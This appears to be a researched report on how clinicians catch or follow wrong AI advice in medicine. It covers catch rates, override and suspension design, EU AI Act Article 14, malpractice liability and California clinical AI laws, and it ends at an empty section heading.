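Researchers can avoid planting errors if they collect enough cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples both with and without an AI model. The model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses (2.3%), and none of these errors was planted.

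When the model was wrong, pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of 120 cases (21.7%). In 93 cases, their final diagnosis matched the model's wrong one. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so most of the matches are not clear evidence of automation bias. In the other 12, the model turned a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one.

The low catch rate therefore mostly reflects cases that were difficult for both pathologists and software. But some pathologists abandoned correct diagnoses after seeing a wrong prediction. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses can have been right without AI, so the wrong prediction overturned at least 31% of the correct ones. An experiment that recorded only final answers could not have distinguished difficult cases from abandoned correct diagnoses.

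The published counts also allow a test of whether review reduced errors. Pathologists with AI help confirmed 4,327 correct diagnoses and corrected 477 that they had got wrong without it, which makes 4,804 right in total. The rest follows by subtraction:

| Model's prediction | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,778 | 366 | 5,144 |
| Wrong | 26 | 94 | 120 |
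| Total | 4,804 | 460 | 5,264 |

The model alone would have made 120 errors. Pathologists who reviewed its output made 460, because they corrected 26 wrong predictions but reached a wrong diagnosis in 366 cases where the model was right, a wrongful-override rate of about 7%. Without AI, the pathologists made 905 errors, so the model nearly halved their errors, but their review made its output less accurate.

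Removing the pathologists on this evidence would be rash. The model might make more mistakes on samples from another hospital, where the staff and equipment prepare slides differently, and the counts treat all errors as equally harmful. But a hospital that worried only about over-reliance would try to make these pathologists more sceptical, even though they got far more diagnoses wrong by rejecting correct predictions than by accepting wrong ones.

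### Why the catch rates cannot be averaged

Even among tasks with a measurable catch rate, the results vary widely.

| Task and reviewing clinicians | Share of advice that was wrong | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 20% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 25% | About 50% |
| Chest X-rays, internal and emergency doctors | 25% | About 38% |
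| Replies to patients, primary care doctors | 22% | 25% to 35% |
| Lung samples, pathologists | 2.3% | 22% |

An average of these figures would not describe any real tool. Clinicians get practice at doubting a tool when it errs often, but the pathologists saw a wrong prediction in only about one case in 44. If errors had been that rare in the mammography study, its radiologists might have caught an even smaller share of them.

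How easy an error is to see matters at least as much. In the experiment that kept or deleted the AI's results, the same radiologists using the same supposed tool caught about 20% of false alarms when the result would be deleted, but 73% of the results that called a cancer normal. Gaube and colleagues likewise found that wrong advice was especially harmful when the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss things anyway.

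The difficulty of the case also limits the catch rate. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 228 physicians, those working without AI chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time. A 47% catch rate on those cases would mean that wrong advice did no damage. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that clinicians' unaided accuracy was about 73% in a study of respiratory failure by Jabbour and colleagues, so a 47% catch rate in that study would be a serious loss of accuracy.

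Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by asking pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. Half the images had a time limit. The limit did not make experts abandon correct estimates more often, but their errors were larger when they did, a difference that counting only right and wrong answers would not have shown.

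Researchers also measure the effect of wrong advice differently. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% figure covers correct judgements that wrong advice overturned. It isn't comparable with an 80% failure rate among inexperienced mammogram readers, which includes cases they might have got wrong without the advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had physicians rank the outputs of three AI models and counted it as over-reliance if they ranked a wrong output first, even if all three were wrong.

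In a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of an incorrect judgement by 26% across tasks such as reading heart tracings and giving drugs. This supports the general claim that wrong advice misleads clinicians, but it wouldn't help a hospital predict how many bad sepsis alerts its nurses will catch.

### How written cases differ from a ward

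Written cases can overstate how often clinicians will fail. They leave out the patient, who is often the best source of contrary evidence. A participant given only a label and an outcome can't notice something like the catheter that Hart saw. Participants may also accept bad advice to finish sooner, since no real patient will suffer. On a ward, a pharmacist, a later blood test or the patient's own complaint can also expose an error that the first clinician missed.

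In one trial in live care, doctors showed less sign of deferring to AI than the experiments would suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so doctors had probably not copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison did not measure how many wrong assessments the doctors received or rejected.

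Written cases can also make clinicians look safer than they are. Participants know somebody will mark their answers, and those in Qazi's trial had 12.5 minutes per case with no other patients to look after. An editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues warned that ordinary time pressure is likely to worsen automation bias, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. An hour-long experiment can't reproduce the trust that builds over a year of mostly correct output.

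*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies use fixed written cases. These cases usually already include the facts needed to reject the advice. In a real consultation, the doctor is still deciding what to ask and examine when the tool makes its suggestion. A doctor who accepts a sepsis flag early may never examine the patient below the collarbone, and so have no reason to doubt the order for fluids.

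## How overrides are designed and tested

A reviewing clinician who doubts an output can still fail to stop it, because the software may make refusing slow or leave the resulting orders in place. Hospitals and vendors can fix this with ordinary engineering and test the fix on dummy patients. Getting clinicians to recognise which outputs to doubt is harder. Researchers have tried adding warning colours, showing the AI's answer later, providing explanations, and hiding doubtful answers. Most of these designs help somewhat when the AI is wrong, but most also have drawbacks.

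### From the screen to the bedside

If the Nevada sepsis alert reads only "high risk", the nurse has nothing to check. If it lists the low blood pressure, the time of the last blood test and the patient's dialysis status, she can see which facts the software used and may notice that one is missing.

The nurse then needs an easy way to refuse an alert. When accepting takes one click and refusing takes a physician's approval, as it did for Beebe, a busy nurse has a reason to accept alerts she doubts. Refusing can also be too easy, because people get used to dismissing alerts without reading them, including correct ones. Requiring one click and one reason to accept or refuse would keep the effort about equal.

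When a nurse rejects a sepsis flag, the software must also cancel whatever the flag has already started. The flag may have opened an order for fluids, requested blood tests, paged a second nurse and added the patient to a list for the next shift. If "reject" only closes the window on her screen, a colleague could still start the fluids ten minutes later. One solution is to hold every order until somebody accepts the flag, so that no treatment is given if a message is lost. But that delays care for patients who do have sepsis. A hospital might hold the fluids, which can injure a dialysis patient, and let the blood tests go ahead.

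The system should then record why she refused, distinguishing objections to the alert from objections to the order. If the only available reason is "alert incorrect", a refusal like Hart's would count against a model that may have been right, and nobody would look at the protocol.

Reasons for accepting advice are also worth collecting. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave a reason whenever they revised a mammogram reading after seeing an AI result. When they changed the category, the reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI flagging something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A hospital that asks for reasons only when staff reject an output would miss this information. However,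 these reasons are self-reported, and people in the accountability experiments were poor judges of their own checking.

Finally, someone has to review the override record, and the named clinical owner is the natural choice. If 8 of the 12 refusals in a month mention dialysis, the owner can change the protocol for those patients, which no single nurse's override could do.

### Switching off the whole tool

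To suspend a tool, a hospital needs someone to give the order, a way to carry it out and something to replace the tool. The owner can give the order, with a deputy covering nights and holidays. Hospitals may grant this authority more readily if the owner can suspend part of a tool as well as all of it. For the sepsis alert, the owner could detach the fluids order and leave the flag, hide the flag for dialysis patients, switch the alert off on one ward, or switch it off everywhere. The first two carry much less risk than the last, so a cautious committee might let the owner make those changes without its approval.

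A suspension takes full effect only when the tool's last output stops influencing care, which can be well after IT disables the software. Old flags may still be on screens and handover lists, and orders may still be waiting for a nurse. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the hospital needs a way to cut the connection itself, or it will depend on the vendor's help desk, even on nights and weekends.

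When a sepsis alert is switched off, nurses who have come to rely on it may take its silence to mean that nobody on the ward has sepsis, and so fail to act on cases it would have flagged. Every screen therefore has to show that the alert is off, and the ward has to return to another method of screening.

That method may take a lot of nursing time. Suppose the alert covered 200 patients and nurses replace it with a three-minute check of each patient every four hours. Each round takes 10 hours of nursing time, so six rounds a day take 60 hours. A hospital that has not planned for those hours does not really have a fallback, and the alert's physician owner will hesitate to suspend it.

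### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers what clinicians can do while using a tool more thoroughly than what happens afterwards. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the hospital to put in place.

| Step | Closest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|
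| See the output and its basis | Article 14: overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output |
| Refuse the output | Article 14: overseers can disregard, override or reverse it |
| Stop the orders that follow | Article 14 covers reversing an output but does not mention orders based on it |
| Record the reason | Article 26 requires hospitals to keep automatic logs; neither article requires reasons |
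| Read the record | Article 26 requires monitoring but no review of overrides |
| Suspend the tool | Article 14: a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state |
| Provide substitute care | Neither article mentions it |

The European Commission's text sets no minimum catch rate, so a provider can satisfy the override provision by making overrides possible, even if clinicians catch few errors. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. Planted errors still misled the physicians in Qazi's first trial after 20 hours of training. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, whereas Article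 14 has no similar rule for an AI diagnosis.

These duties start on 2 August 2028 for most AI medical devices, though they may change before then. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that industry groups asked lawmakers to regulate such devices through the medical device rules alone. Lawmakers refused, so most of these devices will have to meet both sets of rules.

But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes a new mechanism that lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where sector-specific law already has equivalent ones. The Commission has until 2 August 2028, the day the duties begin, to adopt an act clarifying how the mechanism works. A separate proposal to revise the device rules would leave the AI Act only a limited role for medical devices. Hospitals can use Article 14 as a checklist now, but they can't assume it will apply to their tools in its present form.

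### Warning colours

Qazi's team tested two cues together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured light.

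Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. Under the trial's registered rules, the light turned red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who had the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract does not give separate results for cases with sound and faulty advice. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, the gain on the three faulty cases was about 15 points. If the cues made physicians doubt sound advice, the gain on the faulty cases was larger, but scores on the others fell. The abstract also does not report whether the cues slowed physicians down.

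The physicians saw both cues, so the trial cannot show which one helped. A general warning may help by itself. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for invented diseases, and concludes that warnings reduce how much bias people pick up from an AI system.

The coloured light may work less well on a ward than in the trial. The researchers wrote the trial's errors themselves, so the rating models had a reasonable chance of spotting them. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models may make it too, and one of the three raters was a version of the model that gave the advice. If the raters shared the mistake, a confident wrong rating would encourage the physician to accept it.

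Real errors are also rare, which makes a red light less reliable. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, 89% of red lights mark a real error. On a ward where 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the light turns red for 40 of those and for 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 30% of red lights mark a real error. Staff may start to ignore red lights if seven in ten are false alarms.

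### Judging before or after the AI

A clinician who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. Of the physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering, while 43 answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

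| | No AI | AI second | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | – | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

Chance could explain the overall difference between the two orders, but physicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9%. This seems to favour showing the answer straight away, but the trial provides little evidence about how often physicians catch AI errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% by itself, so a physician who deferred to it would usually gain.

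The "no AI" scores come from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI. Nobody took a second look without AI, so some of the gain from 75% to 82% could have come from physicians reconsidering their answers. After seeing the AI, these physicians scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

When the physician went first, their answers unexpectedly influenced the AI's analysis. The model was supposed to analyse each case separately, but the physicians had pasted in their own answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor could easily take this agreement as confirmation. To get two independent opinions, a hospital would have to run the model before entering the doctor's answer, and display the result only after the doctor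 had answered.

Evidence on how people respond to wrong AI advice favours forming an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a study by Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with AI help. Those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion deferred to it more. This was true even of physicians, and the effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation. Physicians' accuracy otherwise held up well against bad advice.

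Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's does not fully protect people from its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points.

Judging first may also take longer. In Everett's trial it added 57 seconds a case, a difference that chance could explain. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, that would add about half an hour a day. But the hospital would have a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI, so the owner could count how often doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing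 the tool's output.

### Explanations

An explanation should help a clinician see why an output is wrong, but it can also make a wrong output more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice, including its real mistakes, in one of three formats.

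| Format of the advice | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists followed wrong advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% (first on the list) | 80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The third column covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

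Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists' improved ability to judge whether the advice was correct. The figures support this in the comparison with the ranked list, but not in the comparison with a single unexplained diagnosis, where radiologists in both groups followed wrong advice equally often. The reasoning may have helped more by persuading them to accept good advice. The model was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps, but an analysis that adjusted for its accuracy still favoured the step-by-step format.

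These percentages are also based on few model errors. The model was wrong in four cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it gave a list, and these were not all the same cases. A radiologist also counted as rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if they replaced it with another wrong one. The poor result for lists raises doubts about the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support, which favoured software that offers several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others.

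Explanations of AI advice on images involve a similar trade-off. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. A *local explanation* drew a box around the suspicious area, while a *global explanation* showed similar images from earlier cases.

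| Physicians' accuracy | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians who saw a box also spent less time considering the advice and trusted it more quickly, whether or not it was right. Yet their accuracy when the AI was wrong was only slightly lower with boxes than with similar images. In 1,000 readings with 40 wrong outputs, these rates would give about 900 correct diagnoses with boxes and 829 with similar images. The boxes would produce 72 more correct diagnoses when the AI was right and one fewer when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its display only to maximise the catch rate would pick the similar images and have many more errors overall.

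This calculation assumes that physicians would behave the same way when errors are rare. It also weights all errors equally. If the AI's few mistakes were mostly missed cancers and the physicians' own mistakes were mostly needless follow-up scans, the similar images could still be the safer choice.

However, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found two studies in which clinicians relied on AI just as much when it came with explanations or was more closely integrated with their work. This fits Price's point that clinicians often miss a biased model even when they have tools meant to explain it. An explanation can help only if it contains something the clinician can check against the patient. A box in the wrong place on an X-ray might help the clinician spot an error, but a fluent paragraph that leaves out the dialysis catheter would not.

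### Withholding doubtful outputs

Software could avoid misleading clinicians by withholding outputs that are likely to be wrong and leaving clinicians to decide those cases alone, an approach called *selective prediction*. Developers usually evaluate it by computer simulation and assume that clinicians perform as well when an output is withheld as they do without AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians worked through written cases, based on real records, of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of them or none. Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with a tool that scored each condition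 separately. In three of those six cases, at least one score was potentially misleading. For about half the clinicians, the software replaced the potentially misleading scores with the message "the model defers to you".

| Decisions about the affected conditions | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
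| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores returned unneeded treatment to its rate without AI but did not reduce missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians would still miss about 42, compared with 31 without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure.

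Clinicians may have taken a withheld score to mean that the condition was absent. All of them had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this, but they may not have absorbed the instruction. The scores still shown could also have drawn attention to the other conditions. If the tool rates heart failure as "likely" and shows no score for pneumonia, a doctor may prescribe a diuretic but forget the antibiotic.

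Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. Practice with such tools may help. But Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether this difference was statistically significant, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the increase.

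The researchers knew each patient's diagnosis, which no real tool does, and used it to hide every wrong score, along with a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. A real tool has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, so it will display confident mistakes and hide some useful answers. In *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, Roy (2026) proposes software that checks its own uncertainty and the clinical context, then passes doubtful cases to a person. Roy has not yet tested it on clinical data, and the clinicians who receive those cases might undertreat in the same way.

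### Checking that an override works

These trials can help a hospital choose a design, but the hospital still has to find out how its own staff use that design. One way is a usability test with planted errors, in which staff work through simulated patient records on the screens they use on the ward. Like the mammography study in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the test could start with correct outputs so that staff can come to trust the tool. The hospital should make the later errors rarer than they were in that study if it can run the extra cases.

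The planted errors should include the faults the hospital fears most. For the sepsis alert, that means cases involving dialysis patients for whom the standard fluids would be dangerous. The test also needs plenty of correct outputs so the hospital can count wrongful overrides and measure how long each decision takes. The minimum pass mark is the break-even catch rate, below which review adds more errors than it removes. Using simulated records avoids endangering patients, but staff who know about the test will probably be more alert than usual.

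A second check covers what happens after someone clicks "reject". A tester creates a dummy patient, triggers the alert, rejects it and then looks everywhere the alert could have had an effect, including the medication list, the laboratory queue, the pagers and the next shift's handover. The tester should also reject the alert after an order has gone through, because the software may handle that case differently.

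One successful test of an override doesn't prove much. Even if a rejected output triggers no action in any of 60 varied tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 tests and no failures, the limit falls to about 1%. Automated scripts can run 300 tests and repeat them after each software update, since an update could break a connection that used to work.

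A suspension drill tests the people as well as the software. The hospital picks an inconvenient time, such as a Sunday night, and asks the owner or deputy to suspend the tool. Observers time each stage:

| Stage | Example time |
|---|---|
| Reach someone with authority to suspend | 25 minutes |
| Reach someone who can switch the alert off | 50 minutes |
| Stop new alerts on every ward | 15 minutes |
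| Clear old flags and waiting orders | 40 minutes |
| Start manual screening on every ward | 60 minutes |

In this example, the software is off after 90 minutes, but old flags and orders can affect patients for another 40 minutes. If the ward starts manual screening only when everything else is finished, it has no sepsis screening for 100 minutes. Starting manual screening before switching off the alert would close that gap. A better list of phone numbers might save most of the first 75 minutes, far more than any faster off switch could.

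Actually switching off the alert is the best test, but it leaves patients without an alert that may be useful. A hospital can reduce the risk by first running the manual checks alongside the alert, or by rehearsing the decisions in full and switching the alert off on only one ward.

### Why an override rate proves little

Software can count overrides automatically, so the override rate is a tempting measure of whether clinicians are checking a tool. But two tools with the same rate can differ enormously in safety. Suppose each draws 50 overrides per 1,000 outputs:

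| Per 1,000 outputs | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 45 | 25 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 5 | 75 |
| Wrongful overrides | 5 | 25 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 25% |
| Total errors after review | 10 | 100 |

Clinicians catch 45 of Tool A's 50 errors but reject 5 correct outputs, so their review cuts the total to 10. They catch 25 of Tool B's 100 errors but reject 25 correct outputs, so the total stays at 100. A dashboard that reports only the override rate, 5% for both tools, would not show this difference.

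Changes in the number of overrides over time are just as hard to interpret. If overrides of Tool A fell from 50 to 20, the vendor might have fixed a fault, or nurses might have stopped reading the alerts. A rise could mean that the tool has got worse, that staff have become more careful, or that a new nurse dislikes the tool.

To tell the tools apart, the owner has to review some of the 950 outputs that clinicians accepted from each tool. A random sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain about eight errors for Tool B and, on average, half an error for Tool A. Reviewing the overrides as well would show that 90% of those for Tool A were justified, compared with half for Tool B. The reviewers should judge each case without knowing what the tool advised or what the clinician decided, because either could sway them. At 15 minutes a case, reviewing 100 accepted outputs and 50 overrides would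 take about 38 hours for each tool.

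## Liability and retaliation for clinicians who override

A clinician who doubts an output and can quickly reject it may still accept it because rejecting it could lead to a lawsuit or a disciplinary meeting. Patients can generally win damages only if they were harmed, but an employer can punish a nurse for an override that harmed nobody. The reviewing clinician mainly bears both risks, though a named clinical owner may also face some legal risk.

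### Four possible outcomes

| | The tool was right | The tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | The patient gets good care and nobody complains | The patient may suffer harm; the clinician can point to the tool but may still take the blame |
| Clinician rejected it | The patient may suffer harm, and the record shows that the clinician overruled correct advice | The patient avoids harm, but often nobody finds out, and the employer may still object |

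Patients usually have grounds to sue only if the clinician followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice. Hospitals rely on clinicians to reject wrong advice, but a clinician who does so gets no legal credit, because without an injured patient there is no case.

Suppose a clinician thinks an output has a probability p of being wrong. Following it brings blame F if it is wrong, and rejecting it brings blame R if it is right. Rejecting it carries less expected blame when:

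p × F > (1 − p) × R, or p > R ÷ (F + R)

If clinicians are blamed equally for following a wrong output and overriding a correct one, they protect themselves by overriding any output they think is more likely wrong than right. This is also best for patients if the two mistakes do equal harm, so the prospect of blame encourages good judgement. But if a wrongful override brings three times as much blame, clinicians protect themselves by overriding only when they are more than 75% sure that the output is wrong. A nurse who is 60% sure that a sepsis alert is wrong would then help her patient by rejecting it but protect herself by following it.

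Retaliation raises the threshold for overriding further because an employer can punish any override, right or wrong. If wrongly following the tool and wrongly overriding it each bring 100 units of blame, and every override brings 20 units of trouble with a manager, the threshold rises from 50% to 60% confidence that the tool is wrong.

Liability also depends on the kind of error. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm orders a scan the patient does not need, and few patients sue over an extra scan. F is then close to zero, so rejecting the alarm is the safer choice for the radiologist only if the alarm is almost certainly false. Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher at Brown University, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, saying that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI and that patients face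 anxiety, discomfort and follow-up tests as a result.

When the tool finds nothing wrong, fear of a lawsuit can instead encourage clinicians to use their own judgement. A radiologist who suspects a bleed that the software missed risks little by ordering another scan and a lot by ignoring the suspicion, unless jurors excuse radiologists who miss the same thing as the AI.

### What mock jurors blame

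Jurors may well excuse clinicians who agree with a mistaken AI. Michael Bernstein, also at Brown, and his colleagues wrote a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist misses a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. Penn State reports that in the team's earlier work with this case, mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the bleed than if the AI had detected it.

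Telling mock jurors how often the AI makes mistakes also reduced the blame. Suppose 1% of scans show a bleed, and a tool flags 90% of scans with a bleed and 10% of scans without one. In every 1,000 scans, it will flag 9 with a bleed and 99 without, so one flag in 12 is correct. A juror who knows this can see why a competent radiologist might reject a flag. A named clinical owner who audits the tool could supply the hospital's own figure for false flags, which would help defend colleagues as well as find faults.

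In an experiment published in Nature Health in 2026, the team randomly assigned 282 people to read one of two versions of the case. In both, the AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

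Nearly 75% of the mock jurors said the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. According to the university's announcement, jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but its percentages imply an increase of about 40%.

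The second reading reduced the blame, but the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. A hospital could therefore lower its legal risk by adopting this workflow without catching more bleeds. The experiment also changed both the number of readings and whether the first came before the AI's result, so jurors may have valued an independent first opinion or simply rewarded extra effort. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result, would have helped separate these explanations.

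Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment on treatment advice by Kevin Tobia of Georgetown University and colleagues. They showed each person in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four cases. In each case, an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the physician's decision harmed the patient.

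Tobia and colleagues found that two facts governed people's judgements: whether the treatment was standard and whether the physician had followed the AI. They called this the "follow both" model. It implies the following pattern:

| AI recommended | Physician's response | Treatment was standard | Physician followed the AI | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepted | Yes | Yes | Lowest |
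| Standard care | Rejected | No | No | Highest |
| Nonstandard care | Accepted | No | Yes | In between |
| Nonstandard care | Rejected | Yes | No | In between |

The risk of blame therefore puts the most pressure on physicians to follow the AI when its advice is conventional. When the advice is unusual, neither following nor overriding it fully protects them, and they have more freedom to do what seems best for the patient.

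Hart, the Nevada nurse, was in the worst position in this table because he rejected standard care that the alert had triggered. If the woman had died of sepsis, jurors might have thought he rejected both the software and normal practice. He would have had to persuade them that normal practice is different for a patient on dialysis.

Tobia and colleagues see their results as encouraging because the findings suggest that fear of lawsuits need not deter physicians from using AI. But if jurors are lenient towards physicians who follow AI, physicians have less reason to question it.

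### From mock jurors to courts

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and those that reach trial can take years, so researchers use hypothetical cases to get evidence that real ones rarely provide. These experiments can show which facts make ordinary people more or less inclined to blame a clinician, but not how often patients sue, what a hospital pays to settle, or which arguments a judge will allow.

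A real jury also hears lawyers and expert witnesses and then deliberates. An expert might explain that the bleed was too faint for most radiologists to see, which could matter more than the number of readings.

The share of people who blame a radiologist is also not the same as the share of trials the radiologist would lose. In a California civil trial, nine of 12 jurors must agree on a verdict. If each juror had a 75% chance of faulting the radiologist and they voted without discussion, about 65% of juries would have at least nine votes against the radiologist. If each juror's chance were 53%, about 11% would. Deliberation could widen or narrow this gap. Participants in the 2026 experiment also judged only the duty of care, whereas a patient must also prove that a breach of that duty caused the injury.

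Bernstein says that people's views of AI, and of human liability when doctors use it, are changing quickly. The results could therefore become outdated within a few years. They also cover only physicians, and a nurse who disobeys a protocol may get less benefit of the doubt.

The experiments tested how jurors assign blame, not whether the threat of blame makes clinicians more accurate. In the Chinese trial of responsibility statements, telling physicians they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy.

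### California's two new laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two clinical AI bills on 30 September 2026, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to AI that produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output to support decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

*Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. They may not let AI perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or let it direct unlicensed staff in performing them. A violation counts as unprofessional conduct, which the state's medical board and other licensing boards can punish.

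The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed it, arguing that its definition of AI could cover widely used tools that other rules already regulate, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026).

AB 1979 requires hospitals to preserve clinical judgement, but the summary mentions no protection for clinicians whose judgement the hospital dislikes. The bill might not have helped Beebe, because her hospital could argue that the physician whose approval she needed was the licensed professional exercising independent judgement.

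SB 503 requires developers and the organisations that deploy their tools to make reasonable efforts to identify systems that could give some groups worse care because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of such bias. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and test results. Deployers must monitor a tool's effects and deal with the problems they find.

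This could help a doctor who unknowingly follows biased advice, as in Lawton and colleagues' insulin example. Under SB 503, the hospital should have documents on how well the tool's data represented different ethnic groups. If the hospital never passed this information on, the doctor would have a better argument that the hospital was at fault.

Newsom also signed SB 947, which from 1 July 2027 bars employers generally from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone. If a hospital used software to score nurses on how often they overrode alerts, a manager would need other evidence before disciplining or dismissing a nurse over a bad score. The law would not stop a manager who disliked a nurse's overrides from punishing her for them.

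### AB 2575 and the dispute over retaliation

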